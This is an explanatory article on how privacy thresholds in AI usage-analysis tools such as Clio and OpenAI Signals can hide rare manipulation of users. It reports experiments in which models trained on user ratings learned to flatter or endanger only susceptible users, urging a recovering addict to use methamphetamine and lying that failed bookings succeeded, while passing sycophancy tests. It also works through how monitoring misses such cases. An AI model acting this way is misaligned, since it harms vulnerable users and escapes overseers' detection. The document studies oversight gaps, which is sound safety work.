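# How privacy thresholds in AI usage analysis can hide rare, severe manipulation

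## How companies study conversations without reading them

Usage analysis is the study of real conversations with an AI assistant to learn how people use it and how it affects them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both study samples of hundreds of thousands or millions of conversations or messages. Their researchers usually do not read the text. Software summarises or labels it, then removes the smallest groups or adds random noise to the figures, and the researchers work from the resulting categories. There are good reasons to protect users' privacy this way, but it also makes it difficult to see a severe harm that affects only a few people, such as an assistant manipulating a small number of vulnerable users.

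### Why companies want to know

Developers test their models before release, but benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) "can only test for issues we think to look for", as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) write in *Clio*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's system for usage analysis. Conversations with real users can reveal problems those tests miss. When Anthropic released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer desktop, its staff ran Clio over a large sample of the conversations in which the model did so, because they did not expect their own list of risks to be complete.

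Other questions are economic. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reviewed data published by OpenAI's economists and found that practical guidance, which includes tutoring and health questions, had overtaken writing as the most common use of ChatGPT. Such figures show what people use an assistant for and how quickly that changes.

A company may also want to know whether its assistant is good for the people who use it. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that measures Claude's effect on how people think, work and relate to one another. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached AI tended to track their wellbeing more closely than how much they used it. Manipulation is also a matter of how the assistant affects people, and a table of topics doesn't show those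 effects. A conversation about a failing marriage is listed under the same topic whether the assistant's advice was sound or ruinous.

### Why people should not simply read the conversations

The main argument against reading conversations, the most direct way to study them, is how much private information users put into them. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, observe that people describe medical symptoms to chatbots, ask for legal advice and disclose personal circumstances, in far more detail than they would type into a search engine. Health is the largest subject in Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT conversations that 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share. It accounts for about one in ten conversations, and about one in eight around five and six in the morning. In a survey reported in DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy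 Problem* (2026), a third of users said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest in that result, but it fits with what the other studies found. Employees also paste in their employers' business information.

Tamkin and colleagues add that the work would be bad for the readers, since it is repetitive and some of the material is distressing. There are also far too many conversations to read. The title of United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the scale of ChatGPT's traffic as of 2025. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day and each took one minute to read, a person working eight hours without a break could read 480. The company would need more than 200,000 readers to keep up.

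### The common design

Most usage analysis systems therefore use a language model instead of a human reader. For each conversation, the model writes a short answer to a question such as "what task is the user working on?", with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. Software then groups conversations whose answers have similar meanings into *clusters*, and a model writes a title and a description for each cluster. The software drops every cluster below the *minimum cluster size* (also known as an aggregation threshold), which is the number of conversations or distinct accounts a cluster needs before anyone may see it. Analysts see only the descriptions and sizes of the remaining clusters.

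Anthropic's system, called Clio until the company renamed it Anthropic Insights on 24 August 2026, works this way. For the 2024 paper, it processed one million Claude conversations and produced thousands of clusters, including dream interpretation and running tabletop role-playing games. In the spring of 2026, the company let outsiders use it too. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions and received answers about roughly 250,000 conversations as categories and percentages.

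OpenAI Signals, the data programme that Rijo examined, uses *classifiers* instead of clustering. These are models that label each conversation, or in this case each message, for a predefined feature. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* page, updated on 26 October 2026, covers messages sent on individual plans from July 2024 to September 2026. Version 3.0 of the data draws on one million messages a month from adult users, excluding people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their data. One classifier picks from 23 labels, which OpenAI then combines into seven topics. The choice of method matters for studying rare harms. Classifiers detect only the features their designers defined, so they can miss unexpected subjects that clustering could reveal, but they can count cases that would never form a cluster of their own.

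OpenAI also treats small numbers differently in Signals. According to the documentation for the first version, OpenAI adds random noise to the counts to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the published results. It also groups rare work activities under "Other". For areas smaller than a country, such as US states, it gives figures only "where privacy thresholds allow". *Urania* (2025), a design by Google researchers, follows Clio's general plan of clusters and written summaries but builds in differential privacy.

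### The conflict

*Manipulation* here means influencing a user's beliefs or choices by exploiting a weakness or bypassing the user's judgement, whether or not anyone intended it. It includes harmful flattery, as when an assistant praises a reckless plan because the user plainly wants praise. A *tail harm* is a severe harm that occurs in a very small share of conversations or users. Manipulation is not always a tail harm, but when it is, the minimum cluster size can hide it.

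The minimum is meant to protect both individuals and small groups. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the web announcement that accompanied the paper, a rare topic might be specific to individuals, and a description of it could expose them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists "small-group disclosure" among the harms that the system must prevent, such as someone learning a sensitive fact about the members of one recognisable local congregation. If the software never shows a cluster that small, nobody can learn anything from its description.

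But the software applies this rule by counting people, regardless of what happened in their conversations. It treats twelve people whom an assistant encouraged to stop taking their medication the same as twelve who discussed an obscure hobby. Hiding a small group's conversations protects the group from exposure, but it also removes the evidence of what the assistant did to them. Better engineering of the rule would not help, because the same act does both. In their list of limitations, Tamkin and colleagues call Clio "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". Their example is a single case of extreme misuse, but the same reasoning applies to harm done by the assistant.

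The conflict is sharpest for intimate subjects. In the appendix, Anthropic compares two clusters, each of which an intruder has narrowed down to the same twenty people. It considers the breach minor if the cluster is about swimming, but much more serious if it is about ending a romantic relationship. So the more sensitive the subject, the stronger the case for a high minimum. But people also confide weaknesses in sensitive conversations, and an assistant could exploit them. Following an outside privacy audit, the company intends to raise its minimums "substantially" in future studies. That is a reasonable response, but it will hide larger groups than before.

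Dropping a cluster removes it from the results that analysts see, but does not by itself delete the conversations, which stay on the company's servers for as long as its retention rules allow. The company could still get at the evidence by counting cases with classifiers, giving some staff a more detailed view, reading the conversations that a classifier flags, or turning to users who consent to closer study.

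### Misuse by a user and harm to a user

Companies do look for small numbers of dangerous conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe a second way of running Clio, which Anthropic has had since 2024 for safety purposes. In this version, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see the results. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* contains the same information for users.

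Clio's main target, however, was *user misuse*, in which a person uses the assistant for something the company forbids and any victims are usually other people. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio found a network of accounts producing keywords to game search engines, another using one elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. All of these produced a lot of similar traffic, which clustering systems are good at finding. More recent safeguards have much the same emphasis. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) discusses fraud, cyberattacks and stolen credentials. It also mentions misbehaviour by the AI itself, but its examples are of agents taking destructive actions, not of how an assistant may affect a user's judgement.

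When an assistant manipulates its user, the user is the victim and has very likely broken no rule. For example, a man might ask an assistant whether his neighbours are spying on him, and the assistant might assure him over several weeks that they are. A search for policy violations by users would be unlikely to flag his account. Even if it did, the usual remedy of banning the user would not fix the assistant's replies. The company would have to change the model, and perhaps find a way to reach him.

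Topic labels would not pick him out either. OpenAI publishes the instructions for its topic classifier, which is told to identify the capability the user is interested in, based on the user's latest message. His question would therefore get the same label even if the assistant had gently disagreed. Anthropic Insights is more flexible because researchers can ask about the assistant's side of a conversation, such as whether it pushes back on the user. The Oxford group in the 2026 pilot did something similar. Anthropic reports that in the group's early results, warmth from Claude went together with more positive users, and refusal or disagreement went together with users pushing back. Researchers can therefore use the tool to study how an assistant treats people, provided that the treatment is common enough to meet the minimum.

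### A running example

A fictional example illustrates the effect of the minimum cluster size. An assistant has 100 million conversations a day and manipulates the user in one particular way in 1 of every 50,000, or 2,000 a day. The company's analysts draw a random sample of one million conversations, which contains about 20 of these cases. Their minimum cluster size is 50 conversations.

Even if the software grouped all 20 cases into one cluster with nothing else in it, the analysts would not see that cluster. Another sample would almost certainly not help, because the number of cases falls between 12 and 29 in about 95% of samples, and the chance of 50 or more is below one in ten million.

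These figures are close to those of real systems. One million is the size of both the Clio paper's sample and Signals' monthly sample. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how an attacker might extract private information from such a system, uses 50 chats as its example of a minimum. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations in which requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. That rate is also 1 in 50,000, or about five conversations in the sample. But those requests came from users trying to misuse Claude, so the rate doesn't show how often any assistant manipulates people.

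If an analyst read 1,000 random conversations from the day's traffic instead of using the software, there would still be a 98% chance of finding no cases.

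## Why manipulation can fall on a small group of users

An assistant can learn to manipulate people without anyone at the company intending it. Developers often use reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores a model's replies and makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score, or *reward*, can come from paid raters, from another model or from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users' ratings appeal to companies because they are free and reflect what customers like. But some people will approve of a reply that harms them. If the model can identify these people, it gets the most approval by giving them the harmful reply and treating everyone else well.

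### A small reward calculation

Suppose users ask an assistant about reckless plans and rate its replies from 1 to 10. Most of them, 98%, give an honest warning a 7 and flattery a 3. The other 2% are susceptible to flattery, and give the warning a 4 and flattery a 9. With these invented ratings, the assistant's average depends on whom it flatters:

| What the assistant does | Rating from the susceptible 2% | Rating from the other 98% | Average |
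|---|---|---|---|
| Warns everyone | 4 | 7 | 6.94 |
| Flatters everyone | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
| Flatters only the susceptible | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

Flattering everyone gets lower ratings than honesty because most users dislike it. It would get higher ratings only if more than four in nine users were susceptible. Flattering only the susceptible users gets higher ratings than honesty however few there are, because each one adds five points and nobody else's rating changes.

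That assumes the model never mistakes one kind of user for the other. Flattering an ordinary user loses the model four points, so flattery raises its expected score only when the chance that a user is susceptible exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. The rarer susceptible users are, the clearer the signs have to be. If they make up 2% of users and the model recognises all of them, flattery raises its average score only if the model mistakes fewer than about one in 39 other users for susceptible ones. If they make up 1 in 50,000, the limit is about one in 40,000.

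### The 2024 experiment

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a language model can learn this selective behaviour. This was an early laboratory result, with small models and no human users. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already had safety training, and tested it in four settings. In the first, it was a therapy chatbot for people with problems such as gambling, drug use or violence. In the second, it booked tickets with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. In the third, it advised people unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and in the fourth, it answered political questions.

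Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. A language model then played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. From every 160 conversations, the researchers treated the ten highest-rated as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only separate good and bad examples. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

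At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. Within a few rounds the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and theft, and the booking assistant was telling users that failed bookings had gone through. The adviser left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and the political assistant agreed with extreme views. The researchers saw similar changes in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

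Not everyone in therapy wants encouragement to relapse, so for that setting the researchers mixed two kinds of user. Each conversation began with notes that the chatbot had supposedly kept about the person. For susceptible users, the notes implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and replies that endorsed the harmful behaviour received higher simulated ratings. For the rest, the notes described someone independent, and replies that discouraged the behaviour received higher ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating the other 98% appropriately. The harm to susceptible users hardly decreased as their share of the population fell.

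One pair of conversations, from a model trained with 10% susceptible users, differed only in the character traits in the notes. In both, a man three days clean of methamphetamine asked whether a small hit would get him through his shifts that week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take it. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it suggested exercise or meditation and offered to help him plan a week without the drug.

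Training can find a tactic that adds only 0.1 points to the average (see the table above) because flattery still adds the full five points in each conversation with a susceptible user, however rare those conversations are. In an online post about the paper, the researchers argue that the absolute number of susceptible users probably matters more than their share. At the running example's rate of 1 in 50,000, susceptible users would still have 2,000 conversations a day, although only some would receive a rating. The experiment didn't test a rate that low, which is a thousand times lower than 2%.

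Feedback from paid raters poses less of this problem than feedback from users, who reveal a lot about themselves before they rate anything. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general.

### What the countermeasures and tests achieved

To prevent the harm, the researchers first mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before the assistant could learn from them. This often helped, but no version they tried worked reliably. In the therapy setting, the assistant still learned seriously harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through the filter. In the booking setting, the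 assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

The researchers also ran public tests of toxic language and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One sycophancy test measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than before training. Adding safety examples made models look better on these tests even though the therapy chatbot remained harmful. The tests detected some changes in models trained entirely on susceptible users. Micah Carroll, one of the paper's two lead authors, later accepted that it was wrong to describe the rise on the quiz test as small for even the most harmful models, since the political assistant's score rose noticeably.

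The tests probably missed the targeted harm because their prompts didn't include notes about a gullible user, so nothing set off the behaviour. Carroll expected much worse scores if the notes were added. A reader of the online post suggested loading each real user's stored memory into the tests. The researchers thought this would be affordable and catch some of the harm, but probably not all of it.

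Sycophancy and toxicity are different from manipulation, and Carroll said the team knew of no suitable public test for manipulation itself. More direct tests now exist. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments that measured how the beliefs and behaviour of participants in the United States, Britain and India changed after they talked to a model about public policy, finance or health. But such a test can still miss a targeted tactic if the model has no evidence that a participant is susceptible.

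### Follow-up work

In the closest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and political settings. They used a different training method, which compares several replies to the same message. Half of their simulated users were susceptible, so they did not retest the 2% result. They again found selective exploitation, though its extent varied by model and setting.

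Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, on a scale from −1 to 1), but more in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72). Safety training seems to explain why larger models exploited users less in therapy, because two mid-sized models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. Most existing safety tests failed to predict which models would exploit users. A sycophancy test predicted this in the advice setting, but not in therapy.

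There is less evidence from real people. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants tried to say goodbye to a chatbot that used one of five manipulative tactics to keep them talking. All five made people stay longer and write more than the control group did. Anger partly explained the extra messages, so a company that rewarded engagement could reward a tactic that annoys its users. Anthropic also found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, in which the assistant may undermine a person's own judgement. Both findings suggest that harmful replies can earn a reward outside a simulation, although neither shows a model learning to pick out susceptible users.

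Another study with real people, cited by Williams and colleagues, is weaker support than it first appeared. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. When they fixed this and other problems in one of the settings, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that it was learning to mislead. They didn't repeat the part with human judges. Carroll also worked on the 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues, and he and his co-authors on the 2026 paper still hold that training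 on *user* feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products.

### Why averages miss it

In the table above, the average approval rating rises from 6.94 to 7.04 when the assistant starts flattering susceptible users, so a company that watched only the average would mistake the harm for a slight improvement. If those users accounted for 1 in 50,000 conversations, the rise would be 0.0001 points.

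A sycophancy score at least moves in the right direction, but not by much. Suppose an assistant flatters users in 10% of conversations, and then a change in training raises this to 90% for one group while everyone else's rate stays the same. The overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their size:

- If the group is 2% of users, the overall rate becomes 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6%, a rise of 1.6 percentage points.
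- If the group is 1 in 50,000 conversations, the overall rate becomes 10.0016%, a rise of 0.0016 points.

In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, chance can easily move a 10% rate by nearly two points in either direction, which is enough to hide the first rise. A sample of one million narrows that to about 0.06 points. The first rise would be obvious, but the second would still be about 37 times too small to notice. To detect the second rise, analysts would have to compare roughly 2.8 billion conversations from before the change with as many from after it. In the running example, that is four weeks of all the assistant's traffic on each side, and a slight shift in what people were asking about could produce a difference just as large.

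Even when analysts can see a rise in the overall rate, they can't tell from it who is affected. The rate goes up by 1.6 points whether the assistant has become slightly more flattering to everyone or drastically more flattering to one user in fifty. To distinguish these cases, analysts would have to break the rate down by type of user or conversation, which requires knowing which groups to look for.

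### Did the simulation make susceptible users too easy to find?

The main objection to the 2024 experiment is that the notes told the model too much. A critic whom Carroll answered online complained that it was "directly told" which users were easy to manipulate. Real users don't come with such notes, and their susceptibility may not be a stable trait. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance varied with how a model framed its message, such as by appealing to authority or urgency, and concluded that vulnerability is "not necessarily a fixed user characteristic". A model might therefore have to recognise a passing state of mind, which is harder than reading a description.

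Carroll agreed that the labels were a poor design choice, but thought they had probably made the harmful behaviour harder to learn. The notes described a user as gullible without instructing the model to take advantage of this, and a model with safety training tends to be more careful with such a person. Further experiments by Williams and colleagues support him. When they replaced the description with an arbitrary difference, so that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the susceptible users faster. When they removed the notes and left only subtle hints in the user's message, the model struggled to tell users apart after one message but could do so after two. The results of Eshuijs and colleagues also fit, since their larger models were more careful when the notes stated a user's vulnerability and more exploitative when they had to infer it from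 a validation-seeking writing style.

This is a good reply, but these extra experiments mostly used populations in which half the users were susceptible, so the penalty for targeting the wrong users was smaller. In the hardest version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, and the model could tell them apart only by what came later in the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. With the ratings from the table, a model with those rates would average about 1.5 points more than an honest one if half the users were susceptible. If only 2% were, it would average about 0.7 points less, and training would push it away from the tactic. Carroll accepted that the question needs more experiments with unreliable cues.

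The objection limits what the experiment can show about rare groups, but it doesn't mean those groups are safe. When susceptible users are rare, a model gains from manipulation only where the signs of susceptibility are very clear. An assistant that remembers past conversations may have such signs for a few people, such as someone who has asked it for reassurance about the same fear every night for a month. Training on approval would tend to concentrate the harm on the people whose vulnerability is easiest to detect.

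## How minimum cluster sizes remove small groups

A company that studies its assistant through clusters of conversations will notice targeted manipulation only if the affected conversations end up in a cluster whose description mentions it. The minimum cluster size is the best-known obstacle, but a rare case can drop out at any of eight steps in Clio, a system Tamkin and colleagues have described in detail.

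### Sampling, summarising and embedding

Clio starts with a random sample. For their overview of how people used Claude, Tamkin and colleagues drew one million conversations from eight days in October 2024, each equally likely to be chosen. For some other analyses, they randomly sampled Claude's replies instead, which made longer conversations more likely to be included. In those analyses, Clio analyzes each transcript only up to the last sampled reply, so it misses any harm that comes later.

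In the running example, the sample contains 1% of the day's traffic, so it leaves out about 1,980 of the 2,000 cases. Sampling also makes it harder to detect harm that builds over several conversations. If an assistant reinforces a man's suspicions about his neighbours in 30 separate conversations, a 1% sample has a 74% chance of missing all of them and only about a 4% chance of including more than one.

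Next, a small Claude model answers a question about each conversation in at most two sentences, without proper nouns. Tamkin and colleagues call the extracted attribute a *facet*. One of their standard questions is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" For the man with the neighbours, the answer might be that the user wanted help judging whether someone was watching him. That answer would be accurate but leave out the assistant's reply, and the later steps work from this summary instead of the conversation.

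Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand and judged 96% accurate. The main errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests. In those cases the model usually kept the more harmful requests, which helps find misuse but would not help here, because the man's request was harmless.

Researchers can ask about the assistant's behaviour instead, but the answers are less certain. Anthropic warns in its 2026 appendix that the published accuracy figures apply to facets about topics, and that the 2024 paper did not validate facets that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotions. If Claude has to name a fault in every conversation, it will name one, so it may label ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". The few serious cases are then mixed with many trivial ones.

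A second model then converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that gives its position in a space where similar summaries are close together. If the summaries record only what users requested, two users' points won't be closer because both users were manipulated. One user may have asked about stopping a medicine, and another about lending money to a new partner. Their points would be far apart, so the 20 cases in the sample may never form a group.

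### How the number of clusters decides what happens

Clio groups the points with *k-means*, a standard algorithm in which the analyst chooses the number of clusters, *k*. The algorithm starts with *k* centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Every conversation ends up in a cluster, even if it fits poorly.

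A small group can disappear in two ways. *Suppression* happens when the group forms its own cluster and the software removes that cluster for being too small. *Absorption* happens when the algorithm puts the group into a larger, ordinary cluster whose summary does not mention it.

The choice of k largely decides which of these occurs. For a sample of one million with 20 similar cases and a minimum of 50, the likely results are:

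| Number of clusters | Average cluster size | Likely result for the 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Absorption into a broad topic |
| 10,000 | 100 | Absorption, unless they differ sharply from everything nearby |
| 50,000 | 20 | A cluster of their own, then suppression |

Few analysts would choose 50,000 clusters, because the minimum would then remove most ordinary topics too. To keep most of their data, they need an average cluster size well above the minimum, so a group smaller than the minimum is more likely to be absorbed into a larger cluster than to form its own and be removed.

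K-means also favours large groups more directly, because it places centres to reduce the total squared distance between the points and their centres. Splitting a cluster into groups of n and m points reduces that total by nm/(n + m) times the squared distance between the two groups' averages. Suppose the algorithm has one more centre to place. Separating 20 harmful conversations from the 980 ordinary ones in their cluster gives a multiplier of 19.6, while splitting a cluster of 1,000 ordinary conversations into equal halves gives a multiplier of 250. Separating the harmful conversations therefore reduces the total more only if their average is more than about 3.6 times as far from the average of the other 980 as the averages of the two halves are from each other.

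Tamkin and colleagues disclose that k depends on the size of the dataset and can be many thousands, but they withhold the exact values. Spammers who knew these values could work out how much coordinated abuse would probably go unnoticed because it was too small to form a distinct cluster. This is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also prevents outside researchers from estimating how large a group of harmed users would have to be to stand out.

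Absorption is harder to notice than suppression. If the published clusters cover 93% of a sample, readers know that 7% is missing. But harmful conversations inside an ordinary cluster add to its count, so nothing appears to be missing. Switching off the minimum, as Anthropic does for its safety work, prevents suppression but not absorption.

Analysts can look for absorbed cases by comparing clusters on a second facet, such as a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning each conversation is. But if 20 conversations in a cluster of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score 1, the average is only 1.08. Tamkin and colleagues used such scores to look for gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers, and omitted clusters averaging below 1.75 from their chart to keep it readable. This cluster would appear on the chart only if nearly 19% of its conversations scored 5.

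### One person with hundreds of conversations

After grouping conversations into clusters, Clio applies one minimum to the number of conversations in each cluster and another to the number of distinct accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not give these minimums, but *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used Clio with minimums of 15 conversations and five accounts.

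The minimum number of accounts prevents one busy user from filling a cluster, whose description would then describe that person. It also hides harm that the same person suffers repeatedly. Suppose that in 300 conversations an assistant urges a woman to cut off her family, and all 300 are in the sample and form one cluster. That is six times the running example's minimum of 50 conversations, but they all come from one account, so the software removes the cluster. With a five-account minimum, it would also remove a cluster of 1,200 such conversations from four women.

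The repetition may make the harm severe and, if the assistant remembers past conversations, may have made the woman a target. But it adds conversations to the cluster without adding accounts.

### Losses after the minimum

Claude next writes a name and a two-sentence description for each remaining cluster. It sees 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster and, for contrast, 50 from just outside it. Claude is instructed to write a name that reflects most of the summaries, "rather than reflecting only one or two".

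If a cluster of 1,000 conversations contains 20 harmful cases, there is a 35% chance that none of them is among the 50 summaries and a 93% chance that at most two are. A model that follows the instructions would leave the harmful cases out of the cluster's name. Anthropic has found that descriptions tend to emphasise a cluster's most concerning conversations, so one alarming summary might still influence the wording. That could reveal an absorbed case, but only if its summary had recorded the harm, and it would misdescribe the other 980 conversations.

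An unusual conversation in a cluster may also look like a sorting error. Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 5,904 assignments and found that, on average, 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 would contain 30 such conversations, more than all the manipulation cases in the running example's sample.

An automated audit then removes clusters whose names or descriptions contain private information. A cluster about a sensitive subject can still pass, and one of the auditor's examples gives the best privacy score to a general description of a user's suicidal thoughts. But a description that depends on an identifying detail, such as the name of a small community, would fail. The audit could therefore remove evidence of a harm confined to one recognisable group, even if the cluster met the minimum size.

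Finally, Clio groups thousands of clusters under broad headings, then groups those headings under broader ones. Claude has to assign every cluster to a heading, even when the fit is poor. In a demonstration on public data, a question about fine-tuning a language model ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A small cluster still exists below such a heading, but an analyst who starts at the top has little reason to look there. Claude's instructions partly counter this by calling for specific names, with a slight preference for ones that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

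### How large a sample would be enough?

A larger sample contains more cases, so it can overcome the minimum if the cases form a cluster. The number of rare cases in a random sample closely follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count from the expected number alone. A sample of 2.5 million has 50 expected cases, but the actual number would fall short almost half the time. For a 95% chance of at least 50, the expected number has to be about 62. At a rate of 1 in 50,000, that takes

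62 × 50,000 = 3.1 million conversations.

This assumes that every case in the sample lands in the same cluster and that the cases come from enough different accounts. If the grouping gathers only some of them, the analysts have to divide by the share it gathers:

| Share of cases gathered in one cluster | Expected cases needed in the sample | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62 | 3.1 million |
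| Half | 124 | 6.2 million |
| One in ten | 620 | 31 million |

The calculation also gives the rarest pattern that a sample of a given size can reliably show. With a minimum of 50 and perfect grouping, a pattern must occur in at least about 1 in 16,000 conversations to appear reliably in a study of one million. In a study of 250,000, the size of those in Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers, it must occur in at least about 1 in 4,000.

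Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81 at 2024 prices. At that rate, a sample of 3.1 million would cost about $1,500, and all 100 million of the day's conversations would cost about $49,000. The team had already analysed nearly 2.3 million conversations to compare languages.

A larger sample helps prevent absorption only if the number of clusters grows with it. With 10,000 clusters, raising the sample from one million to 3.1 million conversations raises the average cluster size from 100 to 310. The expected number of cases rises from 20 to 62, which is still only a fifth of the average cluster size. If the analysts increase the number of clusters to 31,000, the average stays at 100, and the cases have a better chance of forming their own cluster. The cases still need similar summaries, and a larger sample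 cannot recover a reply that the summaries left out.

The result also depends on the minimum of 50. Under the lower limits that Handa and colleagues used, a sample with 20 expected cases would have about a 90% chance of containing the required 15. A company could therefore find this pattern in one million conversations if it used a low minimum, the cases came from at least five accounts, and the analysis put them in their own category.

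### What the validation tests measured

To test whether Clio could recover known topics, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 ordinary conversations in 20 categories, such as financial planning, and 19,488 concerning ones in 18 categories, such as questions about making illegal drugs. Clio summarised and grouped the conversations without knowing the categories, then matched each cluster to the closest category. It put 94% of the ordinary conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and 84% of the concerning ones.

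The researchers attribute the lower score on concerning material partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the invented conversations and the analysis of them. Some categories also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

These results are good evidence that Clio can describe the main topics in a large set of conversations, but little evidence about how it handles rare ones. The ordinary categories averaged 974 conversations each, or 5% of the data, which is 2,500 times the running example's rate of 1 in 50,000. At that rate, a test set of this size would probably contain no cases. Even in a much larger test, a system that misplaced every such case would lose only 0.002 percentage points of accuracy.

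A more informative test would add a few dozen invented manipulation cases to a million ordinary conversations and check whether any published description mentioned them. The published validation does not include such a test. Researchers running one would have to vary the number of cases and their subjects, since 60 conversations about the same medicine are much easier to group than 60 about different personal crises.

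Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They separate Clio's *operational* limits, which better models or prompts might reduce, from *fundamental* ones that come from its design and purpose. They class poor grouping of rare topics as an operational limit. They consider it a fundamental limit that Clio is not useful for finding rare but consequential patterns, because it identifies only patterns that recur across many conversations. They also warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

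### Why the same method works for common uses

Handa and colleagues used this kind of analysis to study which kinds of work people used Claude for, a question it answers well. They had Claude match each of one million conversations to one of nearly 20,000 tasks in a US government database of occupations. They left out tasks below the two minimums, both to protect privacy and to reduce statistical noise. For an economist, a task that appears in three conversations may well be noise, and leaving it out hardly changes the overall picture.

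They then checked whether clusters would give the same answer. They grouped about 2.8 million conversations, matched whole clusters to tasks, and compared the results with those from matching individual conversations. The lowest correlations across the cluster sizes they tried were:

| Level of detail | Lowest correlation (Pearson) |
|---|---|
| Broad occupational categories | 0.95 |
| Individual occupations | 0.70 |
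| Individual tasks | 0.47 |

A correlation of 1 means the two sets of figures rose and fell together perfectly. Clusters therefore reflected broad categories such as computing or education reliably, but single tasks much less reliably.

Handa and colleagues attribute the weak agreement on tasks to the database, which lists many near-duplicates, and to conversations that involve several tasks. Confusing two similar tasks does not affect the results for broad categories when both tasks belong to the same category. This explanation is reasonable, and it means the low figure does not directly measure how often clustering loses rare cases. Errors would still matter, however, if they placed cases of a rare harm under harmless topics.

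For the cluster sample used in this comparison, Handa and colleagues also excluded conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had judged abusive or harmful. That made sense for a study of work, but it means that the strong agreement on broad categories is no evidence about harmful conversations.

### Changes since 2024

The biggest change for small groups is what happens to clusters below the minimum. The 2024 paper describes discarding them. In its 2026 appendix, Anthropic says it still drops small clusters but also merges some that are too small on their own, so some published clusters combine distinct activities. Merging keeps more conversations in the totals, but it can hide a small group inside a larger cluster instead of removing it. For example, the software might merge 20 conversations in which the assistant encouraged someone to stop taking medication with 35 about vitamins. The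 merged cluster would pass a minimum of 50, and its title would probably be about health advice.

Anthropic plans to raise its minimums, which would increase the sample sizes needed. If the minimum in the running example rose from 50 to 100, a sample would need about 5.85 million conversations, with about 117 expected cases, to have a 95% chance of reaching it. The company also plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases. That should make it harder to identify the tools people use, but it could remove a clue that several odd conversations have something in common.

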